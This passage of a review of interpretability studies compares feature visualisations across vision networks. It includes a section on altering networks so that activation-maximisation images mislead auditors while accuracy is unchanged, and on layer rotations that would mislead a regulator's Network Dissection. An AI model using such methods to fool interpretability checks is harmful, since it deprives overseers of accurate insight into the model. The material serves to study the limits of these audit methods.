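|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
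| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are foundation models, meaning networks trained on very large datasets for use in many tasks. All four did worse than ViT-B, a network of the same size trained on labelled images. The size of the gap depends on the heatmaps used for scoring. When the researchers rescored the clicks with heatmaps from another method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4.

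People's confidence was only weakly related to how well they did, with a correlation of 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last for clicks and agreement and second to last for plausibility. Confidence was more informative in the 2023 study, where confident answers were more often right for almost all networks when the examples were photographs. People choosing between two photographs can check their idea against them, while people writing a description have nothing to check it against.

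The study doesn't report how well people would click without any explanation. The features were chosen for their importance to a class, so many of them probably respond to the main object. People might then score well above 50% by clicking on that object, without understanding the feature.

Neither a network's accuracy on ImageNet nor its performance at dividing images into labelled regions predicted these scores. The best predictor was how concentrated the heatmaps were. For a heatmap with $n$ pixel values $x_i$, the measure is

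$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \dfrac{\sum_i |x_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

For a four-pixel heatmap, $H = 1$ when the values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and $H = 0$ when they are all 1. Across the six networks, average $H$ had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click scores and 0.99 with plausibility.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea on individual units in convolutional networks in 2023 and found only weak correlations, between −0.24 and 0.14. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because one compares averages for whole networks and the other compares units within a network. A concentrated response may also help people more when they point to a location than when they choose between whole photographs. With only six networks, some other property shared by the networks with more concentrated responses could be the real cause.

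### What applies to convolutional networks

The finding about elimination applies directly to convolutional networks, because ResNet-50 is one. It affects the absolute scores for convolutional units in the 2023 study and probably those for GoogLeNet in 2020, though nobody in these studies ran the control on GoogLeNet.

The pointing and naming scores come from transformers and from autoencoder features in a single late layer, so they can't show how well people would locate or describe the response of a conv5 unit. The comparison between foundation models and networks trained on labelled images also comes from transformers. The same tasks would work on convolutional units, since their activation maps could be used to score the clicks.

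The experiment also can't show how much highlights help, because participants always saw the synthetic image, the photographs and the heatmaps together. Testing Network Dissection's highlights would require one group that sees the top photographs with highlights and another that sees them without.

### Networks altered to mislead the viewer

Nobody had tampered with the networks discussed so far. But a company that wanted to hide something from a regulator could alter a network so that its pictures mislead. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this for synthetic images.

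They started with a GoogLeNet output that responds to feathers, and built a replacement that gives the same response to photographs but looks like a doughnut detector under activation maximisation. Let $F$ be the original feather response and $D$ the response of a doughnut unit. A small added classifier outputs $E = 1$ for a photograph and $E = 0$ for a synthetic image. With a very large constant $k$, the new unit $A$ can be written as

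$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big)$$

Suppose $k$ is 100. A photograph of feathers with $F = 6$ and $D = 1$ gives $A = 0 + 6 = 6$, the same value as the original unit. Activation maximisation starts from random noise, which the classifier labels as synthetic, so $F = 2$ and $D = 3$ give $A = 3 + 0 = 3$. The search can raise $A$ only by raising $D$, so it produces an image of a doughnut.

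When the researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the units show any picture they chose, such as the Mona Lisa. In a ResNet-50, they used a different method, which relies on synthetic images activating units far more strongly than photographs do. This method gave all 512 units in one layer nearly the same synthetic image without changing the network's accuracy.

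Synthetic images may be a poor guide to ordinary networks too. Geirhos and colleagues made a synthetic image for each class output of an unaltered GoogLeNet. They then compared its activations in earlier layers with those of photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic image's activations were about as similar to those of the same-class photographs as the activations of photographs from other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network can therefore give a synthetic image a high class score while processing it differently from photographs of that class.

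They also proved that knowing which images activate a unit most and least isn't enough to predict its response to other images, unless one already knows a lot about the unit. Suppose unit A's activation rises steadily as an image changes from black to white, while unit B's stays at zero until the image is almost white and then jumps. Both have the same extremes, but a light grey image activates only unit A. The proof rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible network, so it doesn't contradict the 82% that people scored with synthetic images in 2020. It is consistent with the finding that scores fell almost to chance when the new photographs were less extreme.

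The feather-and-doughnut trick doesn't affect which photographs activate a unit most strongly, because the altered unit responds to photographs almost exactly as before. Dissection highlights would also stay the same after the change to ResNet-50, which doesn't alter the responses to photographs. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that Nanfack and colleagues (2024) manipulated the top photographs as well, so combining them with synthetic images isn't a complete defence.

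Changing a few top photographs would hardly affect a Network Dissection label. Nine photographs contain at most 9 × 169 = 1,521 of the roughly 53,500 conv5 values above a unit's threshold, or less than 3%. Rotating the whole layer, as Bau and colleagues did, would affect the labels far more. It removes most of the unique detectors but needn't change any prediction. A regulator who dissected the rotated network might wrongly conclude that it has no information about lamps. Checking the new labels against photographs wouldn't expose the change, because the labels would correctly describe the rotated units.
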